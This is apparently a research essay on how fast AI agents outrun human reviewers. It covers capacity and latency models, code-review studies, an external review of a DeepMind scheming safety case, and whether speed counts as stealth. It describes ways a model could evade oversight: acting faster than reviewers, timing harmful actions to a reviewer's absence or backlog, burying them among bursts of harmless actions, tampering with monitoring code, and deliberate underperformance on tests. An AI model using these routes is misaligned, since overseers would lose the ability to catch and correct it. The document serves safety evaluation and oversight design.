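# Machine speed and human review: what fast AI agents do to evaluations of scheming

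## How speed and volume defeat human review

A human reviewer needs time to read, think and decide. An AI agent, a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, can produce output faster than the reviewer can check it, so a harmful action can get through even if the agent did nothing to hide it.

### Capacity

Suppose, for illustration, that one agent takes 7 actions a minute (commands, file edits, messages) and one reviewer needs 30 seconds to read and judge each action. The agent then produces 420 actions an hour, of which the reviewer gets through 120, or 29%, leaving 300 unreviewed. After an eight-hour day, 2,400 actions are unreviewed, and clearing them would take the reviewer another 20 hours with the agent switched off.

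Let *a* be the number of actions that arrive each hour and *c* the number a reviewer can properly inspect in that time. When *a* exceeds *c*, the reviewer inspects a fraction *c/a* of the actions, and the backlog after *t* hours is (*a* − *c*)*t* actions. If the reviewer takes the queue in order, an action that arrives after *t* hours waits (*a* − *c*)*t/c* hours for review. With the figures above, the wait grows by two and a half hours for every hour the agent works.

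A reviewer could instead keep up by skimming all 420 actions in the hour, at 8.6 seconds each. The chance of stopping a harmful action is the probability that someone reads it times the probability that the reader recognises it as harmful. Sampling lowers the first probability to 0.29. Skimming keeps it at 1 but lowers the second, and whether that is better depends on how much lower. Experiments with timed reviewers would have to measure this. In eight seconds, a reviewer may notice a command that wipes a directory but probably will not notice a changed constant in a long script. A reviewer who samples will miss any sabotage in the unread 71% of actions, however obvious it is.

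| | One agent | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per hour | 420 | 4,200 |
| Share that one reviewer reads at 30 seconds each | 29% | 2.9% |
| Unread after eight hours | 2,400 | 32,640 |
| Hours needed to clear the backlog | 20 | 272 |
| Seconds per action if the reviewer reads everything | 8.6 | 0.86 |
| Reviewers needed to keep up | 3.5 | 35 |

With ten agents, a reviewer has less than a second per action, which is too little time to judge it even by skimming. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list oversight that becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene as one of the failures to expect when many agents are working.

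Reviewers also fall behind before arrivals reach capacity. If *a* actions arrive per hour at random moments and take varying times to read, and a reviewer can judge *c* per hour on average, the standard queueing model gives an average delay of 1/(*c* − *a*) hours between an action and its judgement. For a reviewer who can judge 120 actions an hour, the average delay is one minute when 60 arrive per hour and five minutes when 108 arrive, which is 90% of capacity.

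The 30-second figure is the least certain one here because it treats actions as separate items, while a reviewer often has to understand several earlier steps to judge the current one. Passi and Singh give an example in *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026. They describe Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which was asked which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the raw log ran to 7,230 words. Reading it at 240 words a minute would take half an hour for one trivial question, and the reader might still not know why an agent chose a tool or dropped a constraint.

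Reviewers who save time by checking only an agent's result can miss errors in its steps. This happened in a computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, which tests coding agents on routine tasks. One task was to calculate the average speed of each fruit fly in a video, and then the average across all the flies. The agent used a single fly's speed for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance, and the team discovered the substitution only when it went back over the agent's steps.

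The same laboratory also shows that human review capacity can change. Its lead researcher checks an analysis of leg movements by plotting the left and right legs together. In a walking fly the two lines alternate, and if they do not, an earlier step has gone wrong. One glance at the plot replaces many minutes of reading the log. But it takes an expert to know which plot to draw, and this one can look healthy even when every label is off by one video frame. These cases come from a single laboratory and do not show how common such cases are, but they suggest that the time per action is the figure to question in any capacity estimate, and that it can go up or down.

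### Latency

A review backlog does harm only if an action has an irreversible effect before a reviewer judges it. Review latency is the time between the action and that judgement. A faulty setting scheduled to take effect at midnight leaves reviewers most of a day to catch it. A command that deletes a database with no backup may take two seconds, while the reviewer in the example above needs 30 seconds even with an empty queue.

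Slowing the agent therefore helps only in some cases. If its pace drops from 7 actions a minute to 1, arrivals fall to 60 an hour, the backlog disappears, and latency drops from hours to about a minute. Slowing also spreads multi-step harm over a longer time. A sequence of 20 actions takes just under three minutes at the original pace, so a reviewer who runs five minutes behind will judge the first step after the last one is complete. At one action a minute the sequence takes 20 minutes, and the same reviewer can stop it about a quarter of the way through. But slowing the agent, which here sacrifices six-sevenths of its output, doesn't help reviewers stop quick, irreversible, single-step harm, because a longer pause between commands doesn't lengthen the two seconds that the deletion takes.

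A hold on irreversible actions requires the agent to propose each one and wait, so that none takes effect until a person has approved it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends a version of this called "action gating", together with rules that reserve the reviewer's attention for decisions that need human judgement. Holding only irreversible actions makes the reviewer's workload more manageable. If 5% of the agent's actions are irreversible, the reviewer faces 21 an hour and can spend almost three minutes on each, while the agent carries on at full speed with everything else.

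Ten agents send the reviewer 210 actions an hour, which leaves 17 seconds for each. If the reviewer insists on 30 seconds, agents sit idle and work is late, but the hold still prevents any irreversible action from going ahead without review. Whether this lasts depends on how long the organisation will tolerate idle agents, and on whether the reviewer resists approving actions just to get them working again.

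A hold also works only if someone can tell which actions are irreversible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents that mishandled files and traces 105 of them in part to the user's own review. In 31 cases the approval prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a Python setup script looks routine, yet approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A reviewer might open the script if given three minutes, but will not if given 17 seconds.

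### Attention

Holds and prompts depend on reviewers examining what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues bring together findings from automation research that give reason to doubt they do. People tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong (automation bias), and they agree more readily with a recommendation they see before forming their own view. When prompts repeat, users stop paying attention to what they approve (approval fatigue). In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an underlying "irony of automation", in which operators get less practice as machines do more, so their skill and awareness are lowest when a rare emergency comes. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that overseeing agents weakens the abilities people need to do it.

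In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way, which is more mentally demanding. That seems right as a description of the task. The evidence for a lasting decline in human review is weaker. It includes developers' own accounts of flagging attention and recordings of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, and neither measures how well anyone reviews an agent after six months of doing it. The evidence for short-term effects is stronger. The paper cites earlier studies in which people paid less attention to repeated warnings over time and monitored automation less closely when they had other work to do.

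In their own study, Wu and colleagues asked 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 how they handle the code that agents write and the actions that agents ask to perform. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who were not. The answers are self-reported, the sample was not designed to be representative, and the 61% includes anyone who often approves just one type of action without close review, which may be harmless. Even so, the survey compares two habits within the same person, so general carelessness cannot explain a gap between them.

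For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the three researchers also worked. Hardly any of the developers watched an agent while it ran, and they relied on shortcuts to review its work afterwards. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful record of what it had done, took passing tests as proof of correct code, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. Volume came up as a cause, since each correction could change several files and force the developer to reread everything. One participant, however, claimed to read and approve every line. Most of the developers also gave their agents small tasks, for which a quick look at the end may be enough.

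Time pressure weakens review further. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were in a hurry, and the paper warns against treating a long run of approvals as a sign of growing trust. In 80 of the 290 file-handling reports, users had switched on a mode that allows every action without asking, because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

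Automatic approval is not always a lapse, though. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users allowed automatic approval more often and also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them may have replaced reflexive clicking with a better form of review. How well it works depends on latency, because an interruption only helps if it comes before the agent has finished acting.

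Designers have tried to use the reviewer's attention more carefully. One method confines the agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and automatically approves whatever stays inside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure of 84% fewer prompts with this method. The same cut in the worked example would leave 67 actions an hour, comfortably within one reviewer's capacity, but ten agents would produce 672 and the backlog would return. The protection also depends on how well the sandbox is configured. Other products have the user approve a plan instead of each step. That makes review much less work, but it builds in the assumption that the agent will do what the plan says, which the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study were already relying on.

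### A company that doubled its output

The fullest record of how rising output affects review comes from ordinary software work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The measure of output was the pull request, a set of proposed code changes that colleagues can inspect before it is merged into the main codebase. The company's data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, pull requests per active developer were 2.09 times their early-2025 level, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

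The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer, which He and colleagues call substantive review, fell from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without comment held steady at about half of all pull requests, so their number grew with the total. The median reviewer commented on roughly three pull requests a month throughout, but gave about twice as many silent approvals as before.

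These figures fit the capacity model closely. If each reviewer can give only a fixed amount of real commentary, doubling the load should halve the share of pull requests that receive any, from 39% to about 20%. The actual share was 21%. Review thinned out because the load doubled without a matching increase in reviewers' attention, and this happened at human working speeds. An active developer was submitting about 44 pull requests a month, far slower than 7 actions a minute.

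The company also had a hold, in that a change takes effect only when it is merged, but the hold loosened under pressure. At the worst point, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with substantive review took at least 114 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold had been about 63 hours before the surge and was still around 73 in 2026. Cycle times for the company as a whole did recover, but He and colleagues attribute this to more and more work bypassing human reviewers and going to automated review and, late in the period, automatic approval. Automated review rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. When people did review changes, they still seem to have paid attention. Allowing for size, AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than other work by the same author in the same month.

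Other data mostly point the same way, with some exceptions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source AI research projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter, and reports that human comments per thousand lines of code fell for every type of pull request. Pull requests with traceable AI use were less likely to get a formal review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor. The decline therefore seems to reflect less attention to pull requests in general rather than leniency towards AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026), also on open source, finds that 79.0% of merged pull requests produced jointly by a person and an AI received no outside review or comment. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*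 (2026) finds that pull requests from four of the five agents it covers drew more comments on average than those from human developers, even though the agents' work merged faster. Projects differ in who reviews and why, and comment counts are only a crude measure of attention.

AI assistance for reviewers does not clearly make up the shortfall either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which combines interviews with a survey that had about 1,000 answers on using AI for review, tests whether developers with more exposure to AI reviewing have less trouble with volume. The results do not support the idea that AI reviewing removes the difficulty. The interviews suggest that people turn to AI reviewers because they are already swamped, so causation may run the other way.

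Although human review at He and colleagues' company thinned this much, their indicators of software quality barely changed. The merge rate slipped from 91% to 85%, which they describe as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) declined slightly. After adjusting for how active such authors were in general, they found that in the two weeks after an AI-authored pull request merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

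Review may have held up. Reviewers may have learned which changes deserve a comment, and the automated reviewers may have caught problems that people no longer caught. The small fall in the merge rate fits this explanation a little better than it fits people approving everything, although authors may have abandoned more of their own drafts.

The other reading is that people found a smaller share of the faults. A revert requires someone to notice that something is wrong, so the revert rate is the rate of faults multiplied by the chance of discovery. For example, 1,000 pull requests with 40 faults lead to 20 reverts if half the faults are found and reverted, and 1,000 with 80 faults lead to the same number if only a quarter are. He and colleagues add that the growing total dilutes the share of reverts, that the AI label may favour safer changes, and that their measures miss defects, incidents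 and code that is hard to maintain. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, while pull requests as a whole rose by a factor of 1.8.

Which of these readings is right depends on how faults are discovered. Crashes, failed tests and customer complaints reveal faults even if the reviewer was not paying attention, so a flat revert rate is decent evidence against a surge in obvious failures, which is about as much as He and colleagues claim. It is poor evidence about faults that are found only if somebody reads the code, because reviewers were reading less of it. Silent approval does not prove inattention, since a careful reader may have nothing to add. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a more direct test, in which an organisation plants known errors in an agent's output and counts how many the reviewer catches. Because the number of planted errors is fixed in advance, a fall in the number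 caught can only mean that the reviewer is missing more of them.

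## A safety case that met the problem of speed

In May 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers or users did not intend. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong and colleagues presented this argument as a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. An inability safety case relies on what a model cannot do, so the developer doesn't have to prove anything about what the model is inclined to do. But this one also relied on human oversight, and Google DeepMind acknowledged that a model might avoid that oversight by acting faster than people can. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed the case from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of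 DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* and found that this concern was still unresolved.

### The argument

Google DeepMind's top-level claim is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned, meaning that it had aims its developers did not intend. The claim covers use inside the company, where the worry is sabotage of code, research or decisions. According to Google DeepMind, a misaligned model would need two abilities to do severe harm there. The first is stealth, or skill at acting without its overseers noticing, at the level of the most skilled humans. The second is at least basic situational awareness, the ability to work out facts about its own deployment and use them. If severe harm requires both, the developer only has to show that the model lacks one.

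Google DeepMind offered evidence on both from five stealth tasks and eleven situational-awareness tasks. These are proxy tasks, which stand in for real-world abilities that nobody can test directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than human participants on the stealth tasks and failed the situational-awareness tasks, so Google DeepMind concluded that the model lacked the real-world abilities.

The phrase "top human-level" comes from a comparison with employees. Google DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. Barrett and colleagues point out that this argument holds only if ordinary oversight has been enough, if the company watches AI agents at least as closely as its staff, and if agents resemble staff in the ways that matter to oversight. They looked for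 the threat modelling and examples that Google DeepMind cited for the argument and found little more than a short paragraph of assertion.

An agent that outpaces its reviewers may need less stealth than a human saboteur, so the threshold may be too high. Test scores may also depend on how fast the agent works, or how fast a person has to decide, and not just on how well the agent hides what it is doing.

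### How the reviewers worked

Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in all. They came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, the non-profit SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Together they had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluation, although some had never worked on a safety case.

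The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases. Its standard is that no credible doubt should remain that could change the conclusion. Reviewers look for defeaters, which are specific doubts that undermine a step in the argument if nobody answers them. Two team members each took one branch of Google DeepMind's argument, listed its defeaters and then criticised the other's list. The reviewers published 20 defeaters and credit Google DeepMind with having already named 10 of them.

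The two sides therefore disagree more about what the doubts imply than about which doubts exist. Google DeepMind described its defeaters as important but expected the case to hold in the near future. Assurance 2.0 requires a developer that leaves a defeater unresolved to estimate the remaining risk and explain why that risk is acceptable, and the reviewers found that the case did neither.

To weigh the test results, the reviewers asked how much more likely each result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They graded each result as strong, moderate or weak confirmation, as mixed or neutral, or as disconfirmation. These grades describe the strength of the evidence, not the probability that the claim is true. The reviewers declined to publish numerical values because the numbers would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlap. The two graders valued the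 exercise for making them look at the evidence from several angles, but said its outputs were not directly useful.

### Verdicts on the five stealth tasks

The strongest evidence comes from two tasks. Cover Your Tracks requires the model to complete a cover-up from start to finish, and Classifier Evasion requires it to work under an active monitoring system. A model with excellent, transferable stealth should do well at both. Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't, and Barrett and colleagues count this as real support for Google DeepMind's claim.

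They give less weight to Strategic Rule Breaking, a test described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The model plays a customer-support agent that must resolve as many tickets as possible. Breaking the rules lets it work faster, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. A poor score could mean that the model is bad at hiding violations, but it could equally mean that it plans badly, handles tickets badly or misjudges risk.

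Oversight Pattern and Decision Sabotage provide the weakest evidence about stealth. The reviewers judged their results not much more likely if the model lacks top human-level stealth than if something else explains them, such as persuasion, speed, weak oversight or time pressure on users. They say Decision Sabotage measures a real route to sabotage, but one that depends more on influence than on stealth. They also cite its finding that current models swayed people's decisions without detection between 35% and 56% of the time. A model could do that by hiding its purpose, by arguing well, or by advising someone who has no time to check.

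The reviewers are not quite consistent about these two tasks. When they weigh the evidence, they call both tasks weak, but later in the paper they say the results count weakly against Google DeepMind's claim. The difference is small, but it affects how the five results add up. On the first reading, three tasks lend the claim some support and these two add almost nothing. On the second, these two partly cancel the support from the other three.

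They found moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind designed. They found only weak confirmation that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. This is partly because the tasks mainly test the model by itself, while a deployed agent also has tools, memory and software that chains its actions.

### How time pressure weakens test evidence

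The reviewers' question can be expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is true. A ratio of 1 means the result favors neither hypothesis. Every figure in the following example is invented.

Suppose a model is tested on whether it can steer a user's decision without the user noticing. With unhurried users and no limit on the agent's time, a model with top human-level stealth succeeds in 50% of runs and a model without it succeeds in 10%. A success is five times as likely from the stealthy model, so an evaluator who began at even odds should, after seeing one success, think it 83% likely that the model is stealthy.

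Now suppose the users are under time pressure and 80% of them accept whatever advice they get. The remaining 20% behave as before. The stealthy model succeeds in 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% of runs and the other model in 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 82%. The ratio falls from 5 to 1.1, and a success raises the evaluator's probability that the model is the stealthy one only from 50% to 52%.

A time limit on the agent similarly weakens the evidence from failures. Without a limit, the stealthy model fails in 50% of runs and the model lacking stealth in 90%, so failure is 1.8 times as likely for the model lacking stealth. If a short limit ends 80% of runs before the agent can finish, the failure rates rise to 90% and 98%, and the ratio again falls to about 1.1.

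| Invented test conditions | Result | Chance if stealthy | Chance if not stealthy | What an evaluator at even odds should conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried users, no limit on agent | Success | 50% | 10% | 83% likely to be stealthy |
| 80% of users too hurried to check | Success | 90% | 82% | 52% likely to be stealthy |
| Unhurried users, no limit on agent | Failure | 50% | 90% | 64% likely to lack stealth |
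| 80% of runs stopped early | Failure | 90% | 98% | 52% likely to lack stealth |

An evaluator who overlooks time pressure on users will credit the model with stealth it may not have, because the model succeeds more often when users are hurried. One who overlooks a short time limit on the agent will conclude that the model lacks an ability it may have, because the limit makes it fail more often. The second mistake is more dangerous for an inability safety case, whose evidence consists of failures. Barrett and colleagues mention time pressure on users but do not discuss time limits on the agent. Google DeepMind does recognise that limits affect scores, at least in cybersecurity, where it gave Gemini 3 Pro more steps per attempt than earlier models and warned that this rules out a strict comparison.

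Hurried users also make it harder to compare the model with people. If the 50% and 10% in the example were the figures for a skilled human and a model, the human would lead by 40 percentage points with unhurried users and by 8 with hurried ones. Google DeepMind acknowledged that it had only a few, noisy human results, so it could easily miss a gap of 8 points.

Running more tests helps only if the model can fail them for different reasons. Five independent failures, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.8, give a combined ratio of about 19, which would take the evaluator from even odds to 95% confidence that the model lacks stealth. If all five failures came from the same time limit or the same gap in planning ability, they would provide little more evidence than one. The reviewers doubt that the stealth tasks are independent, and they are more critical of the situational-awareness suite, where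 nine of the eleven tasks depend on whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file.

### Acting faster than the overseers

One of the defeaters Google DeepMind itself listed is that a model could avoid oversight by acting faster than humans. Barrett and colleagues recommend that the company either lower the stealth threshold from top human level or strengthen its claim about the oversight of AI agents. They give the same advice about another listed defeater, that agents may get more opportunities to cause harm than people do.

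How much lower the threshold should be depends on the agent's pace and the kind of harm. In the earlier worked example, the reviewer can read everything an employee does at 60 actions an hour, so an employee who wants to sabotage the work has to make the harmful action look innocent. The same reviewer leaves 71% of the agent's actions unread. If the reviewer samples at random, a single, plainly harmful action gets past about seven times in ten, even if the agent does nothing to hide it.

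The agent's advantage shrinks quickly if the harm takes several steps. Suppose the reviewer will stop the agent on reading any one plainly harmful action. An agent that needs five such actions escapes a little less than one time in five, and one that needs 20 escapes about one time in 800. This assumes that the reviewer reads the sampled action in time, which is doubtful at the agent's pace. Still, it suggests that no single threshold fits every case, because an agent may need almost no stealth for a quick, irreversible act and a good deal of it for a long plan under prompt review.

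The reviewers reach a similar view by a different route. They sketch how a misaligned model could weaken a company's safety software through its routine coding work, leaving gaps for a later model to exploit. They think stealth would help but generally wouldn't be necessary, because people could not reliably check AI-written changes at that speed and volume. They rate this scenario's plausibility as low to moderate and rising. They support the claim about human checking with reasoning but no measurements. Evidence from the software company that doubled its output partly supports the claim, since human review there thinned but did not disappear.

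The alternative is to strengthen the oversight claim, which the reviewers argue in a counter-case is currently weak. A counter-case is a structured argument that the developer has not established its conclusion; it does not have to show that harm will occur. The reviewers object that Google DeepMind never says who reviews the model's work, who can approve its actions, how quickly anyone can intervene or how to shut the model down. They add that agents differ from employees in speed and volume, and that many copies of an agent can share one flaw. The company also has commercial reasons to relax its checks, and the people checking the model's work are likely to scrutinise it less as they come to trust the system. If AI helps to write the monitoring software, a misaligned model could tamper with the system meant to catch it.

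In the counter-case, the reviewers also dispute that ordinary oversight prevents people from causing severe harm. They cite accidents such as the 2024 CrowdStrike outage and Knight Capital's 2012 trading loss. But Knight Capital lost $460 million, less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

Of the two remedies, the stronger oversight claim looks more practical. A lower stealth threshold would require evidence that the model lacks even modest stealth, which is hard to supply when models sway up to 56% of decisions undetected. An oversight claim can be specific and testable. For example, Google DeepMind could commit to a hold on irreversible actions and test its human reviewers with planted errors. But some of the safety would then come from controls on the agent, not only from its inability, and the case would no longer hold wherever somebody removed those controls.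 The safety case's reviewers noticed on first reading that Google DeepMind calls it an inability argument but relies on human oversight, as a control argument would.

### What the review could not settle

The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind. The company clarified its top-level claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers saw no internal documents about risks or oversight, so they can say that the published case lacks evidence on how well people oversee the model, but they can't say whether Google DeepMind has such evidence.

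They also could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it as research. They applied the standard for a deployment decision and had to supply their own definition of severe harm. To counter the developer's bias, they set out to show that the system was unsafe. A research paper is bound to fall short of that standard. This affects how much a reader should fault the case for its missing engineering documents, but it doesn't weaken their point about speed, which concerns the logic of the argument.

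Google DeepMind made the criticism possible by publishing the argument, releasing the evaluations and naming half of the eventual defeaters. The reviewers call the case unusually explicit for the field and say its gaps reflect the field's current state. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) also notes the high level of detail and the open release of the evaluations.

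### Later changes at Google DeepMind

In November 2025, five months before the review appeared, Google DeepMind reported results for Gemini 3 Pro. It kept the claim that severe harm requires basic situational awareness and top human-level stealth, and found that the model solved 3 of 11 situational-awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. It left out one stealth task, Decision Sabotage, without giving a reason. The reviewers would later judge that task to be one of the two least informative about stealth.

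On the other task, Oversight Pattern, Gemini 3 Pro scored much lower than the Gemini 2.5 models, although it roughly matched them on the remaining stealth tasks and clearly beat them in cybersecurity. It is hard to see why a newer model would be so much less stealthy on only one task, and the drop fits the reviewers' suspicion that the score also reflects things other than stealth. Deliberate underperformance could also explain the drop. Google DeepMind looked for this in the model's transcripts and found no examples, though the model did remark that it seemed to be in an artificial environment.

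Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days before the date on the review, makes its rules on stealth and situational awareness more settled by replacing two exploratory levels for misalignment with a "tracked capability level". Once a model reaches that level, the company will periodically assess the remaining risk, including from high-risk internal use, and will consider the model's abilities, its inclinations and the company's defences. The framework requires a full safety case only at higher, "critical" levels.

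The framework defines stealth as the "ability to circumvent basic oversight mechanisms" and does not mention top human level. The exploratory level had already used the same words, so the wording was not a response to the review. Read literally, the definition would cover an agent that gets past its reviewers by working too fast for them, even if it hides nothing.

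## Does a speed advantage count as scheming capability?

Suppose an agent copies a company's customer records to an outside server. It uses its own account and the log records the transfer accurately, but the reviewer is a day behind and reads the entry too late to stop it. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether the agent is capable of scheming or the company simply can't keep up with its own software.

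The definition of scheming capability, which is the ability to scheme successfully, can support either answer. This agent succeeded in getting its action through, but it did not hide anything, and scheming is covert.

### Three views

One view, which might be called the outcome view, is that speed counts as scheming capability. A company needs to know how likely an agent is to succeed in a harmful action where it is deployed, and customers whose records have been taken won't care whether the agent hid the transfer or finished it before a reviewer could step in. Google DeepMind currently defines stealth as the ability to get around basic oversight, which can be read as including speed.

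Consistency also favours the outcome view. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues list among their doubts about the safety case that a model might escape oversight through coding or hacking ability beyond human comprehension. If an agent got a flaw past reviewers because nobody could follow its code, most people would call that a capability of the model, even though a better reviewer would have caught it. An agent that produces more code than reviewers can read is also exploiting a human limit, so it is hard to see why its speed should not count as a capability too.

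On the skill view, speed does not count, because stealth is skill at concealment and an agent that acts in the open has not shown that skill. Barrett and colleagues reason this way when they treat speed and weak oversight as alternatives to stealth in explaining a test score. Their example of Knight Capital also supports the skill view. In 2012 the firm deployed faulty trading code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Nobody could have checked orders at that rate, but the program was not capable of scheming, because it had no aims to hide. The orders went out because the firm's controls failed.

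The trading program gives the skill view less support than it seems to. Scheming capability is what a system could do if it were inclined to scheme, and the program could not have been inclined to do anything. A model with its own aims could use the same speed to scheme. A better argument for the skill view is that speed and concealment need different remedies. A hold on irreversible actions stops an agent that merely acts faster than its reviewer, but not one that can make a harmful action look harmless, because the reviewer will approve it. If an evaluator records both as "capability", the company can't tell from the evaluation which defence it needs.

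On the relational view, whether a speed advantage counts as scheming capability depends on the reviewers as well as the model. In the earlier worked example, one reviewer can read 29% of the agent's actions and four could read them all, so hiring three more reviewers would remove most of the agent's advantage without changing the model. Barrett and colleagues come close to this view when they object that stealth can arise from the tools and software around a model, which can combine innocent-looking steps into a harmful sequence. They advise the developer to evaluate the whole deployed system or limit its claim to the part it tested.

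One might reply that most abilities depend on circumstances. How much a person can lift depends on the shape of the object, but weightlifters can still compare themselves by using standard bars. Evaluators could agree on a standard review arrangement, such as one reviewer with 30 seconds per action. That would make models comparable, but it would not show how a model behaves in a company that gives its reviewers eight seconds.

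### Slowing the agent and giving the reviewer time

Slowing the agent to a human pace, or giving the reviewer more time for each action, would help show how far the agent's success depends on speed. Suppose an evaluator tries all four combinations of agent speed and review time, and measures how often the agent completes a harmful task undetected. These figures are invented.

| | Short review | Long review |
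|---|---|---|
| Fast agent | 60% | 20% |
| Slow agent | 25% | 10% |

Slowing the agent and giving the reviewer more time together cut undetected success from 60% to 10%. The share of this drop attributed to speed depends on which change comes first. If the evaluator slows the agent first, success falls to 25%, so speed accounts for 35 of the 50 percentage points and review time for the other 15. If the reviewer gets more time first, success falls to 20%, and speed accounts for only the remaining 10 points.

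Averaging the two orders gives 22.5 points for speed and 27.5 for review time. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, and its advantage is that the shares add up to the whole drop. But neither change, made in either order, would produce a drop of 22.5 points. Slowing the agent will produce a drop of 35 points at a company with short reviews and 10 at one that already has long reviews.

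The orders give different results because the two factors reinforce each other. A slow agent facing a long review succeeds 10% of the time. Speeding up the agent alone adds 10 percentage points, and shortening the review alone adds 15. If these effects added together, a fast agent facing a short review would succeed 35% of the time, but it succeeds 60%. The extra 25 points are the interaction between speed and short review, and slowing the agent or lengthening the review removes them. Averaging the orders assigns half of the interaction to each factor, but the four success rates give no reason to split it equally.

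Percentage points are more useful than ratios to a company that wants to know how much harm to expect, because they show how many more attempts succeed. Speed adds 35 successes per 100 attempts when reviews are short and 10 when they are long. It multiplies the success rate by 2.4 and 2 respectively, so the ratios alone could suggest that speed matters about equally under both kinds of review.

Neither change removes the last 10% of successes. These happen at a human pace and in front of a reviewer with time to read, so they are a good place to look for stealth. Some may instead happen because the reviewer lacks the expertise to recognise the harm or because the log leaves out the action that mattered, and more time would not fix either problem.

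The 10% also may not include all of the agent's stealth. Suppose the agent disguises an action well enough that a reviewer needs a full minute to see through it. Because a long review would expose the action and a short one would miss it, the disguise would appear in the table as an effect of short review, even though it took skill.

An evaluator who takes the outcome view should report 60% for a company with a fast agent and short reviews. One who takes the skill view would naturally start from the 10%, and one who takes the relational view should report all four figures. The example favours the relational view in one respect, because even the size of the speed advantage depends on the review arrangement. Slowing the agent to a human pace would lower its success rate by 35 percentage points under short review, but by only 10 under long review.

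### Whether the agent chose its moment

Two different agents could produce the same 60%. One works steadily and takes the harmful action whenever the task reaches that step. The other waits to take it until the reviewer has 300 unread items. The log is accurate in both cases, but the agent that waits is using the backlog to hide its action, which should count as stealth even on the skill view.

The test is whether the agent would have acted at the same moment if the reviewer had been available. Suppose the reviewer is away for two hours of an eight-hour day. An agent whose timing has nothing to do with the reviewer should take about 25% of its harmful actions in those two hours. A figure of 75% would be suspicious, but it could have an innocent cause, such as a batch of tests that always finishes at lunchtime. The evaluator can check this by moving the reviewer's break and leaving the work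 unchanged. If the harmful actions move with the break, an innocent cause is much less likely.

To time its actions this way, an agent has to know something about the reviewer's schedule or queue. This is a form of situational awareness, the other ability that Google DeepMind tests, and a company can make it harder to use by withholding that information from the agent. An agent could also create its own cover by producing hundreds of harmless actions just before a harmful one, for which it would need to know only that people read slowly. An evaluator could check whether harmful actions tend to follow such bursts of activity, and whether the bursts stop when reviewers have ample time.

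A negative result is weaker evidence, because an agent that ignores the reviewer's schedule may be unable to exploit it or may not be trying. To test scheming capability separately from inclination, an evaluator would need to ask the agent to exploit the schedule and see whether it can.

### The dispute over AlphaStar

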